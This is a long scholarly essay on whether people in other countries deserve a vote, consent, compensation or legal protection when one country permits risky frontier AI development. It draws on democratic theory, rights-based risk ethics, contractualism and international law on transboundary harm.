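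In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that foreigners must be able to take part in deciding how a border works, or in deciding that citizens may control it alone. He reasons that a democracy must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part, and that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, with police dogs, electric wires and deportations. In his view, a state can't exclude foreigners on the grounds that it answers only to its own people, because drawing the line between its people and everyone else is itself an exercise of power over those outside it. He concludes that the group to which a democracy owes justification has no natural limit.

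The argument then depends on what coercion is, and Abizadeh describes two kinds. A coercive act directly removes some of a person's options, as when a guard holds someone back. A coercive threat announces a future action to stop a person from choosing an option. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that an autonomous life requires certain mental capacities, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence, which means not being subjected to someone else's will through coercion or manipulation. Coercion always takes away independence, even if it leaves the capacities and options intact, so a slave whose master allows many good options is still not autonomous.

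A country that permits a dangerous AI project isn't trying to make its neighbours do anything or stop them from doing anything, and they keep all their options until a disaster happens. If someone released a virus made with the model's help, that person, not the government, would have destroyed those options. The government that failed to forbid the model may be reckless, and recklessness can be as bad as coercion, but it is a different wrong.

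Narrower definitions of coercion make the case harder still. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), Miller distinguishes coercion from prevention and argues that border controls only prevent. If a fence doesn't coerce the person it stops, a laboratory hardly coerces people on another continent who have never heard of it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* would require democratic approval only where coercion is involuntary and indefinite. Exposure to AI risk is certainly involuntary and indefinite, since people can't move somewhere an engineered virus won't reach, but someone would still have to show that the exposure coerces them.

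The permissive country uses force to protect the project, which is coercion in Abizadeh's sense. If inspectors from the neighbouring country came to switch off the computers, border guards would turn them back, and the police would arrest any who got through. But the country would protect a shoe factory in the same way, so if this coercion entitles outsiders to a say over AI, it also entitles them to a say over every guarded building abroad.

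Domination describes the neighbours' complaint better. Fung and Gray summarise Gray's argument that people need influence wherever an unequal relationship allows others to dominate them or to replace their judgement. Even when nothing goes wrong, the neighbours' safety depends on the choices of a parliament they cannot vote out. This explains why exposure to a risk might wrong people before it harms them. But small countries depend on large ones in this way for trade, water and much else, so this argument needs a limit too.

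Abizadeh's distinction between liberals and democrats matters whether or not exposure is coercion. As he describes them, liberals ask whether a government could justify its decision to each person as free and equal, while democrats ask whether those people actually had a chance to take part in making it. A wise autocrat could satisfy the liberals but never the democrats. The permissive government may be in the same position where the hypothetical project saves 6 lives a year in the neighbouring country, because it could perhaps justify the project to the neighbours but has not let them take part in the decision.

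### An electorate of eight billion

Even people who accept the claim in principle doubt that it is workable. If every decision had its own electorate, no electorate would have the stable membership that Miller thinks a democracy needs.

Goodin's answer in the 2024 chapter resembles a federation. National parliaments would still decide domestic matters, and a higher tier with limited powers would decide those that cross borders. Everyone would have one vote for representatives in that tier. He thinks equal votes are fair only if this tier handles many different issues, so that a person with little at stake in one has more at stake in another. An assembly that dealt only with AI would not meet this condition, so his solution depends on a world legislature that also covers matters such as trade and pollution. The United States rejects even a central authority for AI.

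Goodin doesn't expect exposed foreigners to get a vote soon. In *Global democracy* (2010), he points out that in domestic politics people first limited their sovereigns' arbitrary power and made them accountable, and only much later won the vote. Exposed foreigners might likewise demand reasons and accountability before ballots. In 2007 he proposed another substitute for a vote, international law that compensates people affected by a decision. Compensation works better for a foreign fishing fleet than for people whom an AI disaster might kill. A country would have to pay them in advance for their exposure, at a price based on odds that nobody knows.

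### Influence in proportion to stake

A worldwide vote also gives the same influence to someone barely affected by the decision as to someone who may die from it. In 2010, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed distributing power over a decision in proportion to each person's stake in it. As Warren reports their reasoning, treating people as moral equals requires giving them unequal power when their stakes are unequal. This solution is attractive because it reduces the influence of people with less at stake without requiring anyone to draw a line between those who count and those who don't.

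A country's stake is hard to measure because one could count only the danger, the net change in lives, or every life lost or saved. In the hypothetical case, the permissive country expects 5 deaths and 8 lives saved a year, and the neighbour expects 5 deaths and no lives saved. In the table below, each country's voting power is proportional to its stake, and support is the same as at the start of the section, 60 percent in the permissive country and 30 percent in the neighbouring one.

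| Measure of stake | Permissive country | Neighbour | Permissive country's share of power | Weighted vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 5 | 5 | 50% | 45% |
| Net change in lives | 3 | 5 | 37.5% | 41% |
| All lives lost or saved | 13 | 5 | 72% | 52% |

The project fails the first two measures and passes the third. All three measures are defensible, and the voters would have to choose one before they could vote, which is another form of the boundary problem.

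People might also exaggerate their stakes, which Goodin warns is a risk of asking voters how much an issue matters to them. Goodin discusses giving everyone the same number of points a year to spread over the issues they care about. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare a similar scheme with weighting each decision separately by stake. The limit on points discourages exaggeration, since points put on AI can't go to trade or fishing. But the points measure how strongly people feel, and a villager who has never heard of frontier AI would put none on it while facing the same danger as everyone else.

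Warren finds the moral argument for proportional power compelling but opposes unequal votes. Most citizens see an equal vote as public recognition of their equal worth, and he expects weighted votes to look like different classes of citizenship. He would keep votes equal and let other forms of influence vary with need, as when parents have more say than other residents through a parent-teacher association.

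He also counts only effects on fundamental interests, which he defines as people's ability to develop their capacities and to govern their own lives. This excludes trivial complaints, such as missing a film because the cinema is full, but it doesn't settle the AI case. Survival is clearly a fundamental interest, but a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million hardly changes anyone's prospects. Those who think everyone exposed to the risk must have a say need to explain whether a claim depends on the importance of the interest or the size of the effect. If it depends on importance alone, everyone will again have a say in almost every decision.

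### Consent and the power of veto

Informed consent, like voting, can give people a say over danger. Doctors need it from a patient before they operate, and it seems natural to ask the same of companies that build dangerous AI. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who asks the passengers about jumping a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström, a mathematician, compares this with OpenAI's upcoming release of GPT-5. The company's head had asked few or none of the eight billion people the release might endanger.

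Häggström nevertheless concludes that medical consent doesn't fit technologies that affect a whole society. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 that a rule short of an individual veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and shouldn't be called informed consent. But giving everyone a veto would make large projects impossible. Häggström also draws on a 2016 paper by Wong about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. He thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest analogy because it too could change the lives of virtually everyone on the planet.

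The medical model does not fit because refusing an operation mainly affects the patient, while vetoing an AI project affects everyone. Even if only one person in a million objected, 8,000 people would each be able to stop the project. A veto also would not protect everyone's right to refuse, since a patient waiting for the project's medicine never agreed to go without it. A universal veto favors the status quo over every other outcome, and people who are dying under the status quo may reasonably object.

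A vote among everyone affected would not have this problem, because objectors can be outvoted. Critics who say that giving foreigners a say would paralyse every project are usually objecting to a veto. The Roman maxim makes it easy to confuse a vote with a veto, since "approved by all" sounds like unanimity.

Häggström thinks that AI companies still need the collective consent of the population, partly because even a successful project would disrupt work and the rest of society. He would seek it through elections in which AI risk is the central campaign issue and voters are well informed. But each country holds its own elections, so Americans could consent to their own exposure while the nurse in Nairobi still had no say.

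### A hearing instead of a vote

Miller argues that people whose interests are at stake in a decision can usually demand due consideration, sometimes consultation, and only occasionally a vote. For example, job applicants don't sit on the selection committee, and a firm's employees don't help to award the contract that their jobs depend on. Supporters of the all-affected principle often cite a nuclear power station that one country builds close to another's border. Miller answers that other principles can accommodate such cases too, so these cases don't prove that being affected entitles people to a vote.

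Nozick's example of a woman choosing among several suitors supports the same conclusion, since the suitors have no say in her choice even though it may break their hearts. Warren answers that marriage is central to the woman's own self-government, so the suitors' disappointment cannot outweigh it. A country's decision to permit a frontier model isn't private in quite the same way, because the model may kill people who only wanted to be left alone. The job applicants are a better comparison for Miller's purposes, though they chose to apply, unlike people put at risk by another country's model.

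People can influence a decision without voting on it. Fung and Gray mention speaking in a council, protesting, and requiring officials to review how their decisions affect others, and Warren adds advocacy groups and legal standing. A permissive country could publish an assessment of the danger abroad before approving a project, invite objections from the people exposed, and answer them in writing. It could also let foreigners sue in its courts if officials skipped any of these steps. Governments already have some duties under international law to notify and consult one another about dangerous activities.

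Consultation is far more practical than a world electorate and leaves self-government largely intact. But officials can listen and change nothing. A written answer makes that harder, because objectors can check it, and a court that could delay the project would make it harder still. Foreigners would also need the incident reports that California's law doesn't guarantee them, since otherwise they might not know how earlier models had failed.

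Someone must also speak for the people exposed, and their own government may not do so if it is a dictatorship or wants the project's profits. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) ask in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* whether the affected public has had a say in AI rules, through open consultation or representatives. They think this is far from certain, because multinational companies and private standards bodies have prominent roles in writing the rules.

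Fung and Gray open their survey with a case much like AI, from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which helps some regions and brings worse storms to others. Fung and Gray ask whether the countries harmed should have a say even if a well-governed United States approved the project. In the novel, those countries have no democratic way to object, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers. A hearing would at least give them an alternative to spying and force.

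The survey's most modest use of the all-affected principle is as a "democratic tripwire". When a decision damages people's important interests and they cannot influence it, that is a reason to investigate, though the real wrong may turn out to be something else. The political theorist Laura Valentini, for example, could not vote in the Brexit referendum although it affected her greatly. She concludes that she deserved a say because she had contributed to British society, rather than because the result affected her. On her view, someone abroad who helped to build an AI system might have a claim to a say that someone merely exposed to its risks lacks.

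Anna Stilz, another contributor, doubts that having a say protects people well. Minorities such as the Navajo in the United States may have votes but be too few to protect themselves by voting. The neighbour's 50 million people would be about 0.6 percent of a world electorate. Even if all of them had a vote, the other voters could approve a project that might kill 500,000 of them if most of those others wanted the medicine.

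## The case that a vote cannot waive other people's right to safety

People who argue from individual rights hold that deciding who gets to vote cannot settle the matter, because neighbours who were given a vote and lost would be just as exposed as before. They ask what anyone may do to a person, whoever votes for it. A town that approves artillery practice over the next town in a fair referendum still may not carry it out, even if the people living under the shells also voted and lost.

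### What a majority can waive

A patient who consents to surgery and a boxer who agrees to a fight each give up a protection that would otherwise make it wrong to cut or hit them. Jared Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) describes the principle behind such cases. If someone gives clear-headed and informed consent to what an institution does, that consent justifies the institution's conduct toward that person. It does not justify the institution's conduct toward anyone else. Voters who accept the danger of an AI project therefore accept it only for themselves, not for people in other countries.

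Strictly applied, the principle doesn't even cover everyone in the permissive country, because the 40 percent who voted against the project didn't consent either. Some rights theorists think the majority may still waive the minority's protections, since the two groups share institutions and the minority may win the next vote. Others disagree. The position against permissive rules doesn't depend on who is right, because it holds that even if a majority can waive its fellow citizens' protections, it can't waive those of outsiders.

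The dissenters create a difficulty for this position. Warren thinks believers in natural rights should doubt whether any state is justified. If a right makes every state unjustified, it gives no special reason to object to a permissive AI law. Defenders of the position need an account of rights under which a government may build a motorway over some residents' objections but may not endanger another country.

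The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it. In the hypothetical case, a voter in the permissive country may belong to all three groups. If the project saves no one in the neighbouring country, people there are exposed to the risk without benefiting from it or deciding on it.

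### Whether a risk that never turns into harm wrongs anyone

Suppose someone loads one bullet into a revolver, holds it to a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The stranger never finds out. Almost everyone thinks the shooter acted wrongly, but it is less obvious that the shooter wronged the stranger, who has lost nothing. If the shooter did not wrong the stranger, a permissive country could run a dangerous AI project for decades without wronging anyone abroad, as long as the project happened to harm no one there.

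*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, so if only results matter, she did the right thing. But she could not have used that standard when she had to decide, because she did not yet know the result. A parliament voting on AI rules has the same problem. The example shows only that the engineer was reckless, not that the people under the bridge have a complaint.

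One possible complaint about being put at risk is that it causes fear. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines someone announcing that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if the money would fully make up for the injury, you would spend the month jumping at noises. Nozick suggests that imposing a risk may itself cross a person's boundary, perhaps because of this fear.

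Fear is a poor basis for a complaint about AI. A villager who has never heard of frontier models isn't afraid of them, and on this view a government could avoid wronging her by keeping its project secret. Nozick raises this problem in a footnote, where he asks whether the person imposing the risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of paying compensation.

A better answer is that exposure takes away security, which people can lose without knowing it. Someone whose front door no longer locks is less secure, even if no burglar comes and they never notice the fault. The legal scholar George Fletcher holds that everyone has an equal right to security. If he is right, the permissive country takes something from its neighbours as soon as the project begins. The size of the loss depends on the odds of harm, and it may be too small to matter if those odds are low enough.

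### Why nobody can have a right against all risk

If imposing any chance of death on other people violated their rights, nobody could drive through a town or fly over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) concludes that such a strict right "would make human society impossible". Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, and recalls the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. A defender of permissive rules can therefore reply that everyone already accepts some imposed risk of death, and that AI is another such risk.

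The usual answer is that people have a right against risks above some threshold but not below it. Nozick doubts that a believer in natural rights can draw this line in a principled way. In that tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights. If there is no minimum for harms that are certain, it is hard to see why there should be one for harms that are merely possible. He considers lowering the permitted probability as the harm becomes more severe, but someone would still have to choose where to set it.

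Regulators set numerical limits anyway. According to Hansson, the most common proposals treat a risk of death as negligible below 1 in 100,000 or below 1 in a million, and hardly anyone proposes a limit above 1 in 10,000. He stresses that people's acceptance of these risks doesn't prove that they should accept them. In the hypothetical case, a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million comes to about 1 in 125,000 over an eighty-year life. That falls between the two common limits, so a country using the first would permit the project and a country using the second would forbid it.

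A limit on each person's risk also doesn't account for how many people would die at once. Häggström supposes that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. Each person's risk only just reaches the stricter limit, but the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can justify almost anything.

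The 8,000 figure is also a problem for rights theorists, because rights belong to individuals and no individual here bears more than a one-in-a-million risk. Anyone who finds the 8,000 deaths alarming must add something to the theory, such as a separate limit on catastrophes. A threshold can explain why driving is permissible, but not what a country must do before it imposes a larger risk.

### Paying for the risk

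Nozick considers three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates those actually harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed. He sets the problem in a state of nature, where no central authority can decide which risks are valuable enough to permit. His discussion therefore fits relations between countries better than relations between citizens, who have a government to decide for them.

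Compensating only those harmed is the easiest system to run, but it fails when people die, because nobody can compensate the dead and few developers could afford to compensate their families. If the hypothetical disaster happened and a court valued each life at $10 million, compensation for the neighbouring country alone would come to $5 trillion. Nozick asks whether people may impose risks when they have neither the money nor the insurance to cover them. He recognises that forbidding this would restrict freedom even though most uninsured risks never hurt anyone, but he also asks why some people should bear the burden of others' freedom.

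He suggests that if death cannot be compensated, the next best arrangement may be to pay everyone who runs the risk. At $10 million a life and a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 100,000, the permissive country would owe each neighbour $1 a year, or $50 million in total. A government confident of its estimate should have little reason to refuse so small a sum. But if the true chance were 1 in 1,000, it would owe $5 billion a year, so the neighbours could not let it decide which estimate to use.

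Citizens of a neighbouring country might not want to let the permissive country choose the price. Compensation that leaves people only as well off as before gives the whole gain to whoever imposed the risk, and Nozick thinks a negotiated price would usually be fairer. He allows people to act first and pay later only where prior agreement is impossible or very costly. Two governments can negotiate beforehand, and the neighbour's parliament could accept a payment on its citizens' behalf, to the extent that a majority can waive individual citizens' protections at all. If the danger reaches every country, the permissive country would need nearly two hundred such agreements.

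Under Nozick's principle of compensation, a strict country that got the project stopped would probably owe nothing. Nozick thinks you owe nothing to a man whom you prevent from playing Russian roulette on you, and that residents owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they stop from using an unusually dangerous process. People owe compensation when they forbid something that nearly everyone does and that matters in ordinary life. If they ban an epileptic from driving, for example, they should help pay for taxis. Frontier AI looks more like the dangerous process, because a country without it loses a profitable opportunity but remains in the same position as most other countries. However, the permissive country could describe the project as medical research, which is a normal activity. Nozick concedes that descriptions of this kind make his principle hard to apply, since Russian roulette can also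 be described as "having fun".

### Mutual and one-sided risks

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) describes how American law treats two kinds of aircraft accident. An airline must pay when its aircraft falls on a house, even if nobody was careless, but must pay for a mid-air collision only if somebody was careless. Two aircraft in the same sky endanger each other about equally, whereas a house poses no danger to the aircraft above it. Fletcher argues that this difference explains the two rules and much of the rest of accident law. People must put up with the ordinary risks they all impose on one another, but can claim damages for injuries from risks much greater than those they impose in return.

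Fletcher applies this to an English case in which water from a new reservoir broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay. He thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where there were many mills and reservoirs and each owner could have flooded the others.

Most countries host no frontier developer, so they bear risks from frontier AI while imposing few in return, like the house. Countries that host leading developers under similar rules impose similar risks on each other, like the two aircraft. If one of them relaxes its rules, only the extra risk is one-sided. A strict country with its own frontier laboratories therefore has a weaker complaint against a permissive one than Kenya has, and Kenya may have a complaint against both.

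Fletcher contrasts his view with a rival standard in modern law, under which victims recover only if the risk's harms outweighed its benefits. That standard would give the neighbours nothing where the hypothetical project saves 4 lives a year abroad, because the project then does more good than harm. Fletcher would let them claim compensation after a disaster either way, but he doesn't think a one-sided risk entitles its victims to stop the activity, since society may need some people to bear more danger than others. That reasoning is less persuasive between countries, which may have no common society whose needs could justify the burden.

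A permissive government might plead that a rival's AI programme leaves it no choice. Fletcher accepts compulsion as an excuse, and gives the example of a taxi driver whom a court excused for leaping from his moving cab to escape a gunman, although the street was crowded with pedestrians. Fletcher explains that to excuse someone is to recognise that they could not fairly have been expected to resist the pressure, and that this gives no one a right to do the same again. A government that has debated its AI policy for years can hardly claim to have acted under pressure like the driver's.

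In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Adam Slavny argues that there is no compelling moral reason to base liability on whether a risk is one-sided. He argues that two other considerations override one-sidedness, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. The first supports people abroad, who can do little to avoid an engineered virus, while a developer can test its model or delay it. How the second applies depends on the project. If the project saves 6 lives a year in the neighbouring country, those benefits count in its favour even though the danger is just as one-sided.

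### A fair system of risks

Hansson begins by presuming that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, though this right can be overridden. To find out what can override it, he considers and revises several rules in turn.

Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would let some people exploit others, as when a factory enriches a whole country and sickens the people living beside it. Hansson then considers requiring a net benefit for each exposed person. That would stop all traffic, because a stranger's driving does not benefit me. He therefore allows exchanges, so that others may endanger me by driving if I may endanger them in the same way. People can also exchange different risks, as when the neighbours of each of two factories use the other factory's products.

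An arrangement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. In a society with two classes of worker, for example, the upper class might be safe and comfortable while the lower class did all the dangerous jobs and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore permits exposing a person to a risk only within a fair system of risk-taking that leaves her better off.

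A permissive country can plausibly satisfy this rule at home if it taxes the project's profits, funds hospitals and protects its workers. To satisfy it for the nurse in Nairobi, the country would have to show that she belongs to a system that gives her a fair share of the gains. It could point to trade, vaccines and cheap AI services, which might make her better off than she would be with no foreign dealings, but the lower class in Hansson's example was better off in that sense too. A stronger case would require something like guaranteed access to the project's medicines at a price Kenyans can pay.

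The rule also imposes obligations on countries with strict AI laws. Such a country might ban frontier projects at home but buy the medicines that projects abroad produce, leaving poorer countries to face the risk without any share of the medicines. It would then resemble Hansson's upper class, although it would also face the risk and would not have permitted the projects.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and he doesn't define an equitable share. His main contribution is to require a government to show why a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith, may be exposed to a risk. In ordinary risk analysis, the government has to show that the risk is acceptable overall.

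### What each person could reject beforehand

Contractualists start from the individual as well. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Since nobody knows in advance who will die in an accident, contractualists have to decide whether to compare people's prospects beforehand or their outcomes afterwards. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, compares prospects and favours the policy that satisfies the strongest individual claim, no matter how many people share a weaker one.

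Suppose nobody in the hypothetical case knows who will need the medicine, so each person in a country has the same chance of benefiting. The table gives the yearly change in each person's chance of survival, in chances per 10 million.

| Lives saved abroad each year | Person in the permissive country | Person in the neighbouring country | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | −1.0 | Neighbour's claim is stronger; forbid |
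| 4 | +0.6 | −0.2 | Permissive citizen's claim is stronger; permit |
| 6 | +0.6 | +0.2 | Both gain; permit |

These results match a simple count of lives only because the two countries are the same size and everyone in each has the same prospects. Suppose the 8 people saved will come from 800 patients who already have the disease. Each patient gains a 1 in 100 chance of survival, which is 100,000 times what any neighbour loses, so the project passes even if it saves no one abroad. It would still pass if all 8 billion people in the world faced the same risk as the neighbours, although it would then kill an expected 800 people a year to save 8. A strict country that blocked the project would wrong the patients.

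Many people will take this as a reason to reject the test. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the approach has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends comparing outcomes instead. A person who would die in the disaster then has as strong a complaint as a patient who would die without the medicine, however unlikely her death was beforehand. But comparing outcomes brings back the problem of driving. Somebody will almost certainly die on the roads this year, and that person's complaint would outweigh everyone else's convenience.

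Another problem with comparing prospects, Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If the project was justifiable to each neighbour beforehand, the survivors of a disaster seem to have no further claim. Most people would think they do, so a government relying on Frick's test would still need Nozick's or Fletcher's account to work out what it owed them.

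### Living at another country's discretion

All these tests depend on how large the danger is, who bears it and what they get in return. The argument from domination starts with power. A tenant whose landlord can evict her whenever he likes isn't secure even if he is kind, because she has to stay on good terms with him and hope that his mood doesn't change. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as living under someone else's unchecked power, whether or not they use it. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), he extends freedom from domination to relations between states that represent their citizens. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?* (2016), similarly hold that a state is free only if it doesn't dominate its citizens and outside powers don't dominate it.

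For AI, the argument is that the parliament of a country with frontier developers can raise or lower the danger to people abroad whenever it chooses. Those people can plead with the parliament, but they cannot overrule it or move somewhere the danger doesn't reach.

This complaint also applies to some strict countries. A country with leading developers and excellent safety laws could repeal those laws next year, so its neighbours are safe only while it remains willing to protect them. It dominates them because it has power over the danger, and strict rules that it can abandon at will don't reduce that power. A permissive country without frontier developers doesn't dominate anyone in this way, because its lax rules cover little dangerous development.

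Critics can object that a parliament which permits an AI project isn't trying to control anybody and may not have thought about the neighbours at all. But a tenant depends on her landlord even if he rarely thinks about her. Since small countries depend on large ones for much else, defenders need to limit the complaint, and they can restrict it to power over people's survival that those people can neither check nor escape. Nuclear-armed states also have this kind of power, and defenders can accept that they dominate others too.

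The remedy for domination also differs from reducing the risk. If the permissive country signed a treaty that capped the danger, admitted foreign inspectors and imposed penalties it could not avoid, people abroad would no longer depend on its discretion, although they would still be exposed. If it cancelled the project without binding itself, they would be safer but would still depend on its discretion. Someone who cares about both exposure and domination has to ask for a lower risk and a binding promise.

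### The Faust parameter

Häggström reports that in 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction from AI that a person would accept in exchange for its benefits. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent, reasoning that advanced AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. For the present world population, a 2 percent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. It is 200 times the highest limit that Hansson found regulators likely to consider for a risk of death.

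Aaronson's figure isn't obviously irrational. Someone who thought humanity had a 10 percent chance of destroying itself without AI, and that AI would remove that danger, should prefer a 2 percent risk from AI. But the figure depends on how dangerous a person thinks the world would be without AI and how much they value what AI might bring. A parent in Jakarta who expects little from AI may settle on a figure thousands of times lower without making a mistake. Scharding (2021) raises this problem for contractualist tests in *Contractualism and risk preferences*. People differ in how much risk they are willing to take, so some could reasonably reject whatever threshold the test produces.

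A Faust parameter also resembles the consent of a patient or a boxer. It gives Aaronson a reason not to complain if he is exposed to a 2 percent risk, but it gives the parent in Jakarta no such reason. If most voters in the permissive country shared his figure, each of them would have the same reason not to complain, but she still would not have accepted the risk.

Nobody can take an extinction risk alone. If the world adopts Aaronson's figure, the parent must bear that risk too, and if it adopts the parent's, Aaronson must go without whatever AI would have given him. Rights theorists can reply, as critics of national choice do, that withholding a benefit is less serious than endangering someone. That won't convince anyone who believes, as Aaronson does, that the world without advanced AI is very dangerous, and that caution therefore also imposes a risk of death.

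That belief needs evidence that the project would prevent more danger than it creates. Häggström, who doesn't give a Faust parameter of his own, thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages and far above any level he could accept. Others put it much lower. Häggström argues that developers, rather than the people they expose, should have to show before release that the risk is small. A permissive country that took on this burden of proof could not meet it by citing its own voters' tolerance for danger. It would need evidence good enough for people who accept much less.

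## The case from international law on harm to other states

International lawyers start from an existing obligation, the duty to prevent transboundary harm, which requires a government to take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. The duty applies regardless of what the government's own voters want, but it gives people abroad no vote or veto. Relying on it does not require settling who belongs in the electorate or how much danger a person may refuse. The disputes are about how much care a government owes and whether the duty covers AI at all.

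### How the duty developed

In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State, and Canada and the United States took the dispute to a tribunal. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the tribunal's first decision, in 1938, awarded $78,000 for the damage done between 1932 and 1937. In its second decision, in 1941, the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It held Canada responsible even though the smelter was privately owned, and allowed the plant to keep operating under a system of emission controls.

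*Trail Smelter* requires clear and convincing evidence of injury, so it is of limited use to people worried about AI harms that have not happened. *Corfu Channel* (1949) is more useful to them. After two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had warned nobody. The Court held that every state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The duty therefore extends beyond pollution and can cover a danger that somebody else created, but in this form it depends on what the government knew.

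Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, recognises each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources under its own policies. The same sentence makes the state responsible for ensuring that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. The two halves form one rule, though defenders of national choice can quote the first and their critics the second. The declaration is not a treaty, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice confirmed that the obligation in the second half had become part of general international law.

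In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, explains that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina and negotiate before giving permission. The Court found no breach of the duty to prevent pollution and held that Argentina had no veto. A state can therefore break the law by failing to consult its neighbour even if its project does no harm. Argentina gained little, since the only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had acted unlawfully.

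The Court's advisory opinion on climate change, which all fifteen judges supported on 23 July 2025, is its closest to the question about AI. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own climate target, much as each country now chooses its own AI rules. The Court still found that this discretion "is not unlimited", as Earth.Org's *ICJ Advisory Opinion* reports, and that governments must choose their targets with due diligence. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) adds that a state may break its obligations by regulating private companies inadequately. States owe the duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, so a country can complain about another without sharing a border or river with it.

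Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* notes that the opinion is an authoritative interpretation of the law but does not bind states. The comparison with AI also has a weak point, because the judges could rely on decades of agreed climate science, whereas estimates of the danger from frontier AI differ enormously.

### A low probability of disaster

The most detailed account of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to write down and develop international law. States have not made the articles into a treaty, and the UN's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists none. The articles therefore bind states only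 where they restate customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law. Pemmaraju thinks that courts have since confirmed the main duties as custom, but he is hardly neutral because he drafted the articles.

The articles apply to any lawful activity that risks causing significant harm in another state. They define that risk to include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of significant harm. Because the definition combines likelihood and size, a very small chance of catastrophe may fall within the articles even though the same chance of moderate damage does not.

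The hypothetical AI project, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 500,000 people in a neighbouring country, would probably qualify. The Commission's standard example of a grave but unlikely danger is nuclear activity, and the target for new reactors in international safety guidance is a chance of severe core damage below about 1 in 100,000 a year. A disaster from the AI project would be about as likely and would kill far more people than any reactor accident has.

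Nobody knows the odds that a real project will cause harm. The Commission deals with this by using an objective test, under which a risk exists if a properly informed observer saw it or should have seen it, so a developer's sincere belief that its model is harmless makes no difference. But the test works best when informed observers broadly agree. If one competent expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in a million, the test does not determine which of them the government should have believed.

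Once an activity qualifies, the government owes due diligence. This is a standard of conduct, so compliance depends on whether the state took proper care, whether or not a disaster follows. The Commission expects the care of a "good Government", in proportion to the danger, with stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement for very hazardous activities. The standard rises as technology and scientific knowledge advance. The Commission also expects more from rich countries with capable administrations, including those with the leading AI developers.

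Governments have sometimes accepted that weak regulation falls short of this standard. After chemicals from a warehouse run by the company Sandoz poisoned the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had itself failed to exercise due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

### A training run under the 2001 articles

Suppose the project is a four-month training run that a foreign company plans to carry out in a data centre in the permissive country. The company's previous model gave useful help with designing viruses, and the new one will be more capable.

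The duties fall mainly on the permissive country, because the computers are on its territory. If the company's home government also has legal authority over the run, it has duties too. Pemmaraju recalls that developing countries resisted being answerable for dangers that only a multinational understood. They had in mind the Bhopal disaster in India, at a chemical plant that an American company controlled. A country that rents land and sells electricity to a foreign AI developer could make the same complaint. The Commission's commentary only partly addresses it, because a poorer state may do less but must still monitor hazardous activities on its territory.

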